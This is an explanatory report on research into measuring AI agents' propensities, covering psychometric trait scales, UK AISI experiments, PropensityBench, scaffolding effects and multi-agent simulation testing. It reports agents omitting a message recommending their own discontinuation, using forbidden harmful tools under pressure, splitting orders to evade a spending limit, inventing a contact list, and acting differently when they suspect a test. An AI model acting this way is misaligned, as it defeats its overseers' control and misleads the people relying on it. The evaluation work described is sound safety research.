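Llama 3.3's measured propensities rank in the order the instructions specify, though their sizes don't match exactly. Qwen3-4B-Thinking measured as extremely risk-averse when told to have a strong preference for risk. The method still has some use, because it detects large, deliberate changes in most models.

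The method works much less well on the models' own tendencies, which are what a company would want to know before deployment. The paper reports a pseudo-R² for every estimate, a measure of fit on which 0 is no better than a simple baseline and 1 is perfect. For risk aversion at level +3, it is between 0.81 and 0.86 for all twelve models. With no prompt, it is 0.12 or less for eleven of them. Part of the reason may be that a model without much bias gets most of the questions right, which leaves little variation to explain. But GPT-4o and o1 both have an estimate of −1.34, with no prompt and with the neutral prompt, and in all four cases the fit is slightly worse than the baseline. Although the standard error is only 0.02, four identical estimates from two different models look more like a product of the question set than a taste for risk. The default estimates for ultracrepidarianism are more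 convincing, with fits between 0.29 and 0.62.

### Predicting answers to new questions

If the intervals capture something real about tasks, they should help predict success on tasks written for other purposes. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested this on 360 questions, each with a passage of text. Half had an answer in the passage, and for the other half the right response was to say that there was none, so a habit of overclaiming would affect the results. They annotated each question with its demands on 18 capabilities, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the natural sciences, and on the four propensities. They then trained "assessors", small statistical models that predict whether a given language model will get a given question right, and tested them on questions left out of training.

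They scored the assessors by AUROC, the chance that an assessor ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5. The averages over ten models, each prompted to three levels of ultracrepidarianism, were:

| Instructed level | Capability demands only | With ultracrepidarianism | With all four propensities |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.686 | 0.703 | 0.698 |
| 0 | 0.673 | 0.689 | 0.693 |
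| +2 | 0.670 | 0.689 | 0.689 |

On average, then, the assessors ranked about two more of every 100 such pairs of questions correctly once they had the information about ultracrepidarianism. Among the 27 combinations of model and prompt with separate results, the assessor improved in 18, got worse in eight and stayed the same in one.

According to the paper's abstract, propensities estimated on one benchmark predict behaviour on held-out tasks. This experiment doesn't directly test that claim, because the assessors' inputs describe the questions and don't include the measured θ. The assessors learned how each model responds to the questions' demands from its results on other questions in the same set of 360. A direct test would put the θ measured on the multiple-choice questions into the formula with the new intervals and compare the predicted success rates with the real ones.

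Better evidence that the trait carries over to other tasks comes from six existing benchmarks, including questions from the American college and law school admission tests. Adding propensity demands significantly improved the assessors' predictions on benchmarks they had not trained on, but made no significant difference on those they had (p = 0.38). What an assessor had learned about a model's response to these demands was therefore of some use on unfamiliar material. The width of the interval also mattered, since replacing each interval with its midpoint on the 360 questions made the predictions worse in all six comparisons, five of them significantly. A midpoint of 0 could mean that a task requires perfect neutrality or that the trait is irrelevant to it.

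### Twenty-eight scales

Four traits, one of them a preference between colours, are too few to describe an agent that negotiates with strangers. In October 2026, several of the same researchers published *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026), which provides rubrics and questions for 28 propensities, drawn mainly from human psychology and economics. They include cooperativeness, competitiveness, altruism and Machiavellianism, all of which would plausibly affect how an agent treats a counterparty. In one example from the rubrics, the decision-maker needs one more sale to reach its quota, and a colleague asks to share the decision-maker's most promising lead.

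GPT-4o wrote the 8,376 items, each targeting the boundary between two neighbouring levels of a trait, and recorded a target interval for each. GPT-5.1 then used the rubric to assign each item an interval, without access to the recorded one. The two intervals were identical for 30.5 per cent of the items and within one level at both ends for 83.2 per cent.

The second figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the stored intervals come in only six kinds, in equal numbers, and overlap heavily. An annotator that answered "−2 to 2" for every item without reading it would have been within one level at both ends for two thirds of the items. Agreement also varied widely between traits. The annotator matched the stored interval exactly for 62.1 per cent of the cooperativeness items but only 6.2 per cent of the psychopathy items.

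Romero and colleagues say that this comparison checks only whether the annotations are consistent with the items. They do not estimate θ for any model, and they note that nobody knows the right interval for any item, because one model wrote the items from the rubrics and another graded them with the same rubrics. The battery is a tool for future experiments, and there is no evidence yet that a score on its cooperativeness scale predicts whether an agent cooperates.

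### Whether the trait carries over to agents

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues produced most of the tendencies they measured by instructing the models, so the results mainly show how consistently models follow instructions. A tendency that a model acquired in training, without anyone describing it to the model, may not be as consistent. The questions are also unlike an agent's work, because the model answers once, its answer has no consequences, and the other people in the scenario cannot react. What a model says it would do can differ from what it does as an agent. The researchers leave agents and social situations to later experiments, where they expect propensities to matter more.

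The effect of the prompts also weakens the idea of a lasting trait. Llama 3.2, the smallest model, has an estimated risk aversion of −2.79 with no prompt and 1.33 with a prompt saying that it has no systematic preference. A few lines of neutral text moved it by four levels on a seven-level scale. An estimate of θ therefore describes a model together with its instructions. In deployment, counterparties also add text to what the model reads. Models usually give a stranger's message less weight than a system prompt, so this text may have a smaller effect, but the experiment gives no reason to assume it has none.

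The best evidence for lasting traits comes from agents in real use. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (September 2026) analyses records of such use and separates the model's contribution from that of the task and the scaffold. It finds that 179 of 318 candidate behavioural features recur when the same model repeats the same task. Of those, 118 also hold across types of task, and 79 of the 118 distinguish one model from another. However, only 31 of the 79 concern what the agent does. The other 48 are features of language, of the kind that might reveal an author's identity. Agents are also less consistent across tasks than across counterparties who are trying to change the agents' behaviour.

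Studies of models outside agent scaffolds find a similar mixture. According to *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), a model's answers to psychological questionnaires are distinctive enough to identify it, but its profile shifts between English and Chinese. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that the ranking of models on personality traits changes with the task. The median difference behind the ranking is only 0.3 percentage points, so the traits could be stable even if the rankings are unreliable. The paper bases its stronger claim, that deployment context reshapes preferences, on separate experiments in which models chose between pairs of options. *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (2026) warns that a model that is stable under one kind of rewording or on one dataset may be unstable on another.

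Retraining a model can change even a stable trait. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained models towards one trait at a time and measured how the others changed. For example, a model trained to claim that it is sentient often became more power-seeking. The side effects were similar across models trained with the same method but differed between methods. Some changes appeared whichever trait the researchers targeted. A company that rents its model would therefore need to measure θ again after each update, including updates aimed at unrelated behaviour.

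Even if a company knew its booking agent's exact θ and that θ never changed, it would still need the demand interval for each situation the agent might meet. Someone could describe a restaurant program the company has studied and have a model annotate the description, but nobody can do this for an unknown program before the agent encounters it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues suggest annotating new tasks automatically as they arrive, which could help an operator spot a risky exchange in progress but comes too late for deciding whether to deploy. The formula also treats the item as fixed, whereas a counterparty trying to make the agent break a rule can keep changing its request until it finds one whose interval excludes the agent's θ.

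## Experiments that change an agent's conditions

Evaluators can find out by experiment which features of a situation affect an agent's behaviour, even without a formula that predicts how it will behave in new situations. They keep the model fixed, change something about its situation and compare how often it misbehaves. If they randomly choose which runs include the change, and the rates differ by more than chance would explain, the change caused the difference.

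The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, ran such experiments on 23 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) reports 628,653 runs in 11 simulated work settings. Each setting gives the model an opportunity for "unsanctioned behaviour", which means acting on its own initiative in a way that breaks norms or goes against people's intentions. In one, a user asks an assistant to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips, and the assistant may fail to send it. In another, an assistant that picks out important Slack messages for a chief executive may leave out one that recommends discontinuing the assistant.

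### Twelve factors, varied independently

Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 features of these settings. They call six strategic because these should matter to an agent that pursues its own goals.

| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| Whether the model has a stated goal | Instructions to avoid actions that people would disapprove of |
| Whether that goal conflicts with people's goals | Instructions to act independently or to consult people |
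| Whether the model faces replacement or restriction | Instructions on how to reason |
| Whether people will review its actions | The amount of irrelevant material |
| Whether misbehaving would achieve anything | The date of the scenario |
| Whether people can read its reasoning | The label that marks its reasoning |

The strategic factors come from the theory of instrumental convergence, which is that almost any goal gives an agent reasons to preserve itself and gain resources. An agent acting on these reasons should misbehave more when it faces replacement and less when misbehaving would achieve nothing. The date should not affect how much it misbehaves. Järviniemi and colleagues admit that deciding which factors count as strategic is a judgement call.

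For each run, a program set each factor at random, independently of the others. Runs with a goal conflict therefore had, on average, the same mix of threats, dates and instructions as runs without one, so the researchers could attribute a difference between the two groups to the conflict. They could not fit every factor into every setting. The spam filter, for example, never faced a threat.

They then fitted a logistic regression, which uses the same S-shaped curve σ as the psychologists' model of ability:

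P(unsanctioned behaviour) = σ(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)

The term b sets the baseline for one model in one setting, and each c is the contribution of one factor's value in that run. Adding to the sum multiplies the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If a factor multiplies the odds by 1.5, a rate of 0.4 per cent becomes 0.6 per cent, and a rate of 50 per cent becomes 60 per cent. The Bayesian analysis starts with a wide range of possible values for every b and c, then uses the data to narrow that range. When the researchers pooled several models, they kept a separate b for each pairing of model and setting, so general differences between models did not distort the estimated effects.

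Four factors had the largest effects: giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goal and people's, telling it not to do things people would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or to consult people. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary for general readers, puts the effect of a stated goal or a goal conflict at roughly 1.5 times, with some variation between more and less capable models. In 92 per cent of the cases where either factor had a clear effect on one model in one setting, the effect was an increase. The effects of threats were less consistent, and those of oversight even less so.

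Whether misbehaving would work also made little difference to how often agents misbehaved. In some runs, the user was due to meet the email's recipient later that day, so withholding the email would not have kept the information from anyone. An agent that misbehaved to bring about an outcome should have misbehaved less often in those runs. But the effect may be small only because the clue was too subtle, while the goal conflicts often took up several paragraphs.

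To compare the two groups of factors, Järviniemi and colleagues measured how much each improved the regression's fit. For example, the strategic factors might improve it by 30 points on their own and by 20 when added to the non-strategic factors, while all 12 factors together improve it by 60. The strategic share would then be the average of 30 and 20, divided by 60, or 42 per cent. For most of the 17 models with enough data, the share was between 30 and 70 per cent, and it showed no clear trend as models became more capable.

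UK AISI points out that a different choice of factors could have produced a different split, so a share near one half has no special meaning. It nevertheless takes the results as support for the claim that misbehaviour in earlier demonstrations partly reflects genuine misalignment. Järviniemi and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, and one of their findings shows why. Goal conflict had an especially large effect on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models in the chip-purchase setting, where the models almost never withheld the email unless there was a goal conflict. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the models often stopped to ask the user for clarification. This counted as unsanctioned because the decision was urgent, but a conscientious human assistant might have done the same.

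### Why the measured rates are not deployment rates

The chip-purchase setting also shows how much a measured rate depends on the researchers' choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to send the email in 53 per cent of its runs there. The researchers put a goal conflict into about 75 per cent of runs, and the model hardly ever failed without one, so its failure rate with a conflict must have been about 71 per cent. If they had put conflicts into only 10 per cent of runs, they would have measured an overall rate of about 7 per cent.

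They typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their tests, so they reworked the settings until some appeared. They also made the conditions they expected to provoke it more common.

Reworking a test in this way can produce false findings. If researchers keep adjusting a scenario that contains a threat until a model misbehaves, they partly select for chance results. Misbehaviour will then tend to fall after any later change, including removal of the threat, so they may wrongly conclude that the threat caused it. To guard against this, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their adjustments on randomly chosen models and combinations of factors. This makes their comparisons between factors more trustworthy but, as they acknowledge, does not make the settings more like real deployments.

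Rates also varied widely between settings. OpenAI's GPT-5 showed no unsanctioned behaviour in ten of the 11 settings. In the other, it was compiling a review and should have flagged an incorrect automated decision, but it failed to do so in 30 per cent of runs. In another setting, Meta's Llama 3.3 reviewed records of AI systems that had cheated on their tasks and recommended deployment anyway in 7,107 of 7,118 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say that confusion about the task could explain some of the results in both settings, so some of these failures may reflect a lack of ability.

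A company could use this experiment to decide what to test. If its agent's instructions include a business goal that may clash with what customers want, the company has good reason to expect more misbehaviour, but it would have to measure the size of the increase itself. Predicting the effect of several changes at once is harder, because the regression assumes that each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the others are. For a few pairings of model and setting, the researchers ran the same combinations of factors 30 times to see how much of the variation was predictable. The regression accounted for about half of that predictable variation on average when it included extra details of each setting, and often much less when it included only the 12 factors.

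### Pressure when the safe option fails

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) changed an agent's situation during each run, rather than beforehand as the UK study did, by increasing the pressure on it to finish a job that it could not finish safely. The researchers, from Scale AI, the University of Maryland and other institutions, used language models to generate 979 scenarios, which human experts reviewed. The scenarios cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, in which an AI system copies or spreads itself. Combining each scenario with six kinds of pressure gives 5,874 tasks. The pressures are deadlines, financial losses, scarce resources, offers of more power, threats to the agent, and reduced oversight.

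In every scenario the agent has a safe tool and a harmful one, both simulated. The instructions say that the two achieve the same result, describe the damage the harmful tool would do and forbid the agent to use it. But whenever the agent calls the safe tool correctly, it receives an error message reporting a fault in the computer system behind the tool, so it can complete the task only by using the harmful one.

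A run begins with a plain request, and the agent has up to 12 turns to act on it. If it gives up or runs out of turns without using the harmful tool, it receives a message that raises the pressure and gets up to 12 more turns. There are 12 such messages, from increasingly senior senders. A run counts as misuse if the agent calls the harmful tool at any point.

| Model | Misuse without pressure | Misuse by maximum pressure | The same, with a harmless-sounding tool name |
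|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Newer models have superseded all 12, so these figures do not describe current agents. They are still evidence of how far conditions can change a rate.

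*Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) attributes the rise from 18.6 to 46.9 per cent to stress. But agents under pressure also had many more chances to misuse the tool, because a run without pressure lasts at most 12 turns and a full run lasts up to 156. An agent with a constant 2.2 per cent chance of misuse at each of the 13 stages would have a 25 per cent chance of misusing the tool at least once (1 − 0.978¹³). The total for o3 was only 10.5 per cent, so repeated opportunities could account for the whole increase. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 47 per cent, almost exactly the measured rate.

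It gives 39 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash, about half the measured 77.8 per cent, so something must have made misuse more likely in the later stages. The cause could have been the pressure or the growing number of failures with the safe tool. Sehwag and colleagues report that in some models more than 90 per cent of misuse came immediately after a pressure message, but a neutral reminder might also have prompted the agent to try something different. Testers could separate these explanations by sending some agents 12 neutral reminders.

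The effect of the tool's name is easier to interpret, because both versions run to maximum pressure and only the name changes, not the tool's description or the warnings. In one scenario, the harmful tool's name refers either to forcing a privilege escalation or to enabling direct log access. Across all scenarios, harmless-sounding names raised o4-mini's misuse rate from 15.8 to 59.3 per cent. Developers seldom give their tools alarming names, so the higher rate may be more relevant to deployment.

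The average of 46.9 per cent, which Sehwag and Siegel also contrast with the near-zero rate they say deployment requires, applies to only one kind of situation. Misuse in these scenarios would add about 0.05 percentage points to an agent's overall misuse rate if one in 1,000 of its tasks resembled them, and nearly 5 points if one in ten did. Determining which is closer would require records of the agent's work.

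Misuse also varied between domains. For o4-mini, it ranged from 4.3 per cent in biosecurity to 31.3 per cent in cybersecurity, so the average of 15.8 per cent could mislead a company that planned to use the model for network administration.

### Changing the scaffold

A company can also change an agent's conditions by putting the same model in a different scaffold. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models questions from established safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds. The benchmarks cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and refusing harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. In the ReAct scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools, such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first copy may revise it.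 In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results.

Gringras scored 60,112 answers. The table shows the share of safe answers when models responded directly and the percentage-point change with each scaffold.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
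| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| All six | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Much of the map-reduce drop may come from missing answer options rather than the models' inclinations. Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and when a model splits a question into parts, the parts usually omit the options. Gringras restored them in a follow-up with 200 questions on bias and truthfulness. Four of the five models tested recovered between 40 and 91 per cent of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered nothing.

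In another experiment, Gringras asked the same questions with and without answer options. Without the options, the share of non-sycophantic answers rose by 19.6 points. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open ones, so some of that gap may come from the scoring. A company comparing two agents' published safety scores could easily mistake a gap of this size for a difference between the agents.

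Small average changes can also hide large ones. With the multi-agent scaffold, accuracy on the bias benchmark fell from 84.9 to 67.9 per cent when the passage contained the answer, and rose from 96.8 to 98.6 per cent when the correct response was that the answer could not be determined. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that evaluators have to test each combination of model and scaffold separately. The study has a conflict of interest because Opus 4.6 helped build the software that tested it, but the average map-reduce drop is still 5.6 points without that model.

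These results concern the text models produce. None of the benchmarks gives a model an opportunity to do harm, and even in the ReAct scaffold, the models used a tool in only about a quarter of runs.

### Answers and actions

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a model's answers to questions are a poor guide to what an agent built on it will do. In one of their examples, a model could secretly copy itself to avoid replacement. A questionnaire describes the situation in a few sentences, points out the opportunity and asks whether the model would make the copy. They identify four differences between answering that question and facing that situation as an agent.

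The inputs differ because nobody would tell an agent that it had an opportunity to escape. It would have to pick out the relevant facts from a stream of lunch plans, company policies and emails, one of which mentions a model upgrade. Its outputs would be a series of commands instead of a yes or no, and each command might look harmless by itself. It would also see the result of every step and adjust the next, so the influence of mistakes or hostile messages could grow. Its internal processing would differ too, because a scaffold prompts the model to plan, restates its goals and supplies memories of earlier work.

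The most relevant evidence that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite comes from studies in which models usually refused harmful requests in conversation but often carried them out inside an agent scaffold. Other evidence they cite concerns capability. For example, one scaffold raised a model's success rate on a number puzzle from about 7 per cent to as much as 74 per cent. This shows that scaffolds can make models more capable, but not that scaffolds change what models are inclined to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and accept that it is an open empirical question whether models' answers predict agents' behaviour.

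Gringras's experiment does not settle the argument. Two of the scaffolds moved the average score by less than a point, but the models in them still read a short question and gave a short answer, so most of the four differences were absent. Map-reduce made much larger changes to what the models read, and it was the only scaffold with a large average effect.

PropensityBench provides a closer comparison, because Sehwag and colleagues also asked the models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tool in each scenario. The models answered that they were not in more than 99 per cent of cases, yet on average they used it in 46.9 per cent of runs. But the question was about permission, and a model could correctly answer that a tool is forbidden while also predicting that it would use it. A direct test would ask each model how often it would use the tool and compare its answer with what it did.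 The same comparison would show whether trait scores from multiple-choice questions predict how models behave as agents.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may also realise that it is being tested, which adds a condition absent from deployment. Järviniemi and colleagues looked for signs of this in the models whose written reasoning they could read. The Claude 4.5 models often said they suspected that their situation was artificial. Apparent cases in other models turned out to be ambiguous or false alarms. Goal conflicts and threats generally raised the odds that the Claude models would voice this suspicion, but at most doubled them.

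These figures cover only suspicions the models stated, and a model might recognise a test without saying so. They also don't show whether suspicion changed the models' behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues say only that suspicion may make their results apply less well to real use.

If recognition does affect behaviour, it can distort comparisons between conditions as well as overall rates. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the runs that it takes to be real and in 2 per cent of those that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 60 per cent of its test runs, the testers will measure a rate of 5.2 per cent. They then add a goal conflict, which doubles the odds of recognition and so raises the recognised share to 75 per cent. The measured rate falls to 4 per cent, and the testers conclude that the conflict makes the model safer, although it has not changed how the model behaves in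 either kind of run. In deployment, if the model took every task to be real, it would misbehave 10 per cent of the time with or without the conflict. The error could also go the other way, if a model treats an obvious test as fiction and misbehaves more as a result.

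## Simulations with counterparties of known design

UK AISI and PropensityBench tested one agent at a time in scripted surroundings. An organisation that deploys every agent in a system can also test each agent against the counterparties it will meet in deployment, with the same models, instructions and tools.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes simulation as the main tool for testing such systems before deployment. It uses the term for a virtual environment in which real agents interact over time. A complete simulation includes the environment, every agent, the channels and databases that connect them, and the controls that limit what the agents can do, and all of these except the environment can be real.

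An insurer might handle claims with five agents of its own. An intake agent reads the documents, a triage agent sorts the claims, an assessment agent sets the amount, a fraud agent looks for signs of deceit, and a payment agent sends the money. In a test, the insurer has to simulate the claimants and the bank, but not the agents.

The insurer can choose each run's starting state. For example, it might fill the assessment agent's memory with 200 earlier claims to see whether they influence how the agent treats the next one. It can also save the state of the whole system at any handoff from one agent to another and rerun what follows as often as it likes.

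Replays help trace a failure to its cause. Suppose the pipeline pays $48,000 on a claim for $4,800, and the insurer suspects the triage agent's message to the assessment agent. The insurer restores the state just before the assessment agent reads the message and runs the rest of the pipeline 100 times, which produces 62 overpayments. It then corrects the amount in the message, changes nothing else, and runs the pipeline another 100 times, which produces two overpayments. The wrong message explains nearly all of the overpayments from that point on. To find out why the triage agent wrote it, the insurer can move back one handoff and repeat the comparison. It can also test a whole agent by swapping in last month's version and leaving the other four unchanged.

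Tracing does not always lead to one agent. In their 2026 framework, Reid and colleagues point out that harm sometimes arises from many actions that were each reasonable, so no single step is decisive. Correcting any one message might then make little difference, and the insurer would have to change how the agents work together.

### A claims pipeline, tested in stages

The 2025 guidance from Reid and colleagues divides testing into four stages, each with more exposure to real harm than the last: simplified scenarios, a realistic sandbox, a limited pilot, and full deployment with monitoring.

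The insurer might begin with only the triage and assessment agents, 50 invented claims and no means of payment. The triage agent could hand over each claim as a paragraph of text or as a form with fixed fields, such as the policy number, incident date and amount. Reid and colleagues recommend forms because software can check them for missing information. The insurer could test this by deleting the incident date from ten claims and counting how often the assessment agent asks for the date instead of guessing.

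Strict formats can themselves cause failures. *MASLab* (2025) analysed the errors of AgentVerse, a multi-agent framework, running on a 14-billion-parameter model. On a mathematics benchmark, 57 per cent of the failures came from output in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. This result was an outlier and the model was small, but it is a reason to test the format as well as the agents.

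The insurer also needs a suitable measure of coordination. Reid and colleagues warn against counting the messages in which agents express agreement, since two agents can agree on the wrong amount.

In the second stage, all five agents run in a sandbox with a copy of the claims database and a simulated bank. The insurer deliberately introduces errors at the handoffs, a technique called fault injection, and records whether the system contains each error or makes it worse.

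| Injected fault | Contained | Made worse |
|---|---|---|
| The intake agent's message has an extra zero in the amount. | The assessment agent checks the repair invoice and corrects the amount. | The payment agent pays ten times too much. |
| The triage agent's form has no policy number. | The assessment agent stops and asks for it. | The assessment agent copies the number from a similar claim. |
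| The fraud agent does not reply. | The payment agent waits. | The payment agent treats silence as approval. |
| Two records give different accident dates. | The assessment agent refers the claim to an employee. | The assessment agent picks one date, and later agents treat it as settled. |

Early handoffs deserve particular attention. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

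Studying a fault by injecting it takes far fewer runs than waiting for it to occur. Suppose the intake agent adds a zero to one claim in 1,000, and the pipeline overpays in 30 of 100 runs with that fault injected. The fault then leads to overpayment in about 0.03 per cent of all claims, so the insurer would have to run about 10,000 ordinary claims to see three cases. But the injected runs supply only the 30 per cent, so the insurer still needs ordinary runs or past records to estimate how often the fault occurs. Its estimate of total overpayments will also leave out any fault that nobody thought to inject.

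Before the pilot, the insurer makes the sandbox as close to deployment as it can, with the agents' full set of tools, a realistic volume of claims and the badly scanned documents that real claimants send. Reid and colleagues list limited tools, short runs and tidy inputs among the simplifications that make simulations poor predictors. The pilot then uses real claims, perhaps only those below $1,000, and an employee approves every payment. This check protects customers but can hide problems. If the employee keeps filling in missing dates, nobody will learn how the agents handle claims without dates until the employee stops checking.

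Each stage also tests the predictions of the one before. If the pipeline mishandles 1 per cent of claims in the sandbox and 4 per cent in the pilot, the sandbox has left out something important, and the insurer should find out what that is before expanding the pilot.

Reid and colleagues suggest allowing for such gaps in advance by multiplying the failure rate seen in simulation by a safety factor, which should be larger for more complex environments, but they give no method for calculating the factor. Multiplying a simulated rate of zero still gives zero, so after a test with no failures the insurer should multiply the upper limit on the rate instead. With a factor of 3, a limit of 1 per cent becomes 3 per cent. The pilot in this example would suggest a factor of 4, though only for small claims under close supervision.

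### Known design, unpredictable behaviour

Knowing each agent's design is not enough to predict how several agents will behave together. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with an invented retailer that has two agents, one that keeps products in stock and one that limits the cash tied up in unsold goods. The stock agent increases its orders, and the cash agent delays them. The stock agent then marks every order as critical, so the cash agent requires the finance chief's approval for anything above $10,000. The stock agent then splits large orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the retailer loses its bulk discounts and swings between shortages and surpluses.

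If the retailer had tested the stock agent alone, nothing would have blocked large orders, so the agent would have had no reason to split them. Its propensity to evade the spending limit depends on the cash agent, even though the retailer configured both. A joint test could also have missed the evasion by ending too early, since the stock agent starts splitting orders only after several rounds of reacting to the cash agent. The insurer's tests could also be too short if its agents remember earlier claims. Three hundred runs of one claim each, all starting with empty memories, are weak evidence about how the agents will treat their 5,000th claim.

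A real example comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents built on several companies' models share a group chat and files. As Reid and colleagues recount, four of the agents were organising an event in mid-2025 when one, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and the group spent four days searching for it, although humans repeatedly told them that there was no list. Only o3 invented the list, but the long search also depended on the other agents and the shared files.

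Adding a second agent to check the first may help less than expected. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree 33 per cent of the time. An insurer that treats agreement between two agents as confirmation would miss these shared errors.

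Cemri and colleagues (2025) made the best-known attempt to measure failures in multi-agent systems. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they collected more than 1,600 annotated records of runs from seven frameworks and identified 14 types of failure in three groups: problems in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of results.

Reid and colleagues cite an empirical finding that miscoordination between agents accounts for roughly one in three failures. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies Cemri and colleagues' categories to what it presents as its own agents' runs and gives a similar share, 32.3 per cent. The largest component, at 13.2 points, is agents acting against their stated reasoning, which can also happen when an agent works alone. Without it, the share falls to 19.1 per cent, though some failures in the other two groups may involve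 several agents. The newer classification in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failure because the causes often interact. These figures are shares of observed failures, so an insurer cannot use them to estimate how often its own pipeline will fail.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that practitioners cannot tell from an architectural specification alone which of Cemri and colleagues' 14 failure types their system is most likely to show. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes an earlier version of Cemri and colleagues' study, with five frameworks and 150 tasks, in which the researchers refined the agents' roles and the way the system coordinated them. These changes alone were not enough to fix the failures.

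### The cost of testing combinations

The insurer has to repeat its tests because a multi-agent system can produce different outcomes from the same starting state. For one version of the pipeline, 300 runs without a failure put an upper limit of about 1 per cent on the failure rate. But Reid and colleagues warn that rewording a prompt or adding a tool in effect creates a different agent, so the result may not apply to the next version.

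If each of the five agents has four possible configurations, such as two models with two sets of instructions, the pipeline has 4⁵ = 1,024 versions. Testing each version with 300 clean runs takes 307,200 runs. At five minutes a run, that is almost three years of running time, or about 11 days on 100 copies of the sandbox. Adding a sixth agent with four configurations would raise the total to 1,228,800 runs. Lowering the limit for the original five agents from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would take about three million runs.

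An insurer needs to test only one version of its pipeline unless it expects to change it, in which case it can save runs by choosing which versions to test. The obvious approach is to start from the current version and change one agent at a time. Each of the five agents has three alternative configurations, so this gives 16 versions, including the current one, and takes 4,800 runs. These versions include only 70 of the 160 possible pairings of one agent's configuration with another's.

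A different set of 16 versions includes all 160 pairs of configurations in the same 4,800 runs. If two configurations cause failures in more than about 1 per cent of runs whenever they occur together, this test will probably reveal those failures. Changing one agent at a time is therefore a poor way to look for unknown failures, although it is a good way to trace a known one. Even the set that includes every pair can miss a failure that requires particular configurations of three agents, because it includes only a quarter of the 640 possible triples.

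### When a player simulates

Unlike the insurer, which has no opponent in its own sandbox, a party considering a deal may be able to first simulate the AI of a counterparty with separate interests. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses such a case. Alice has savings of $100,000 and is considering having an AI from a company called Bobble manage them. If the AI cooperates, it earns a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble may have instructed it to steal the full $150,000.

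For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to simulate the AI and learn what it will do. She then accepts the deal only if the AI will cooperate. The table shows Alice's gain followed by Bobble's, in thousands of dollars.

| Alice's choice | The AI cooperates | The AI steals |
|---|---|---|
| Trust without simulating | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Walk out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Simulate first | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

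Without the third row, Bobble would gain more by stealing from a trusting Alice than by cooperating. Alice would expect this and walk out, so neither would gain anything.

The option to simulate makes another outcome possible, but Alice will not simulate every time. If she did, Bobble would always cooperate, and she could save $7,000 by skipping the simulation. But if she always skipped it, Bobble would steal. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own choice, so here both must choose partly at random.

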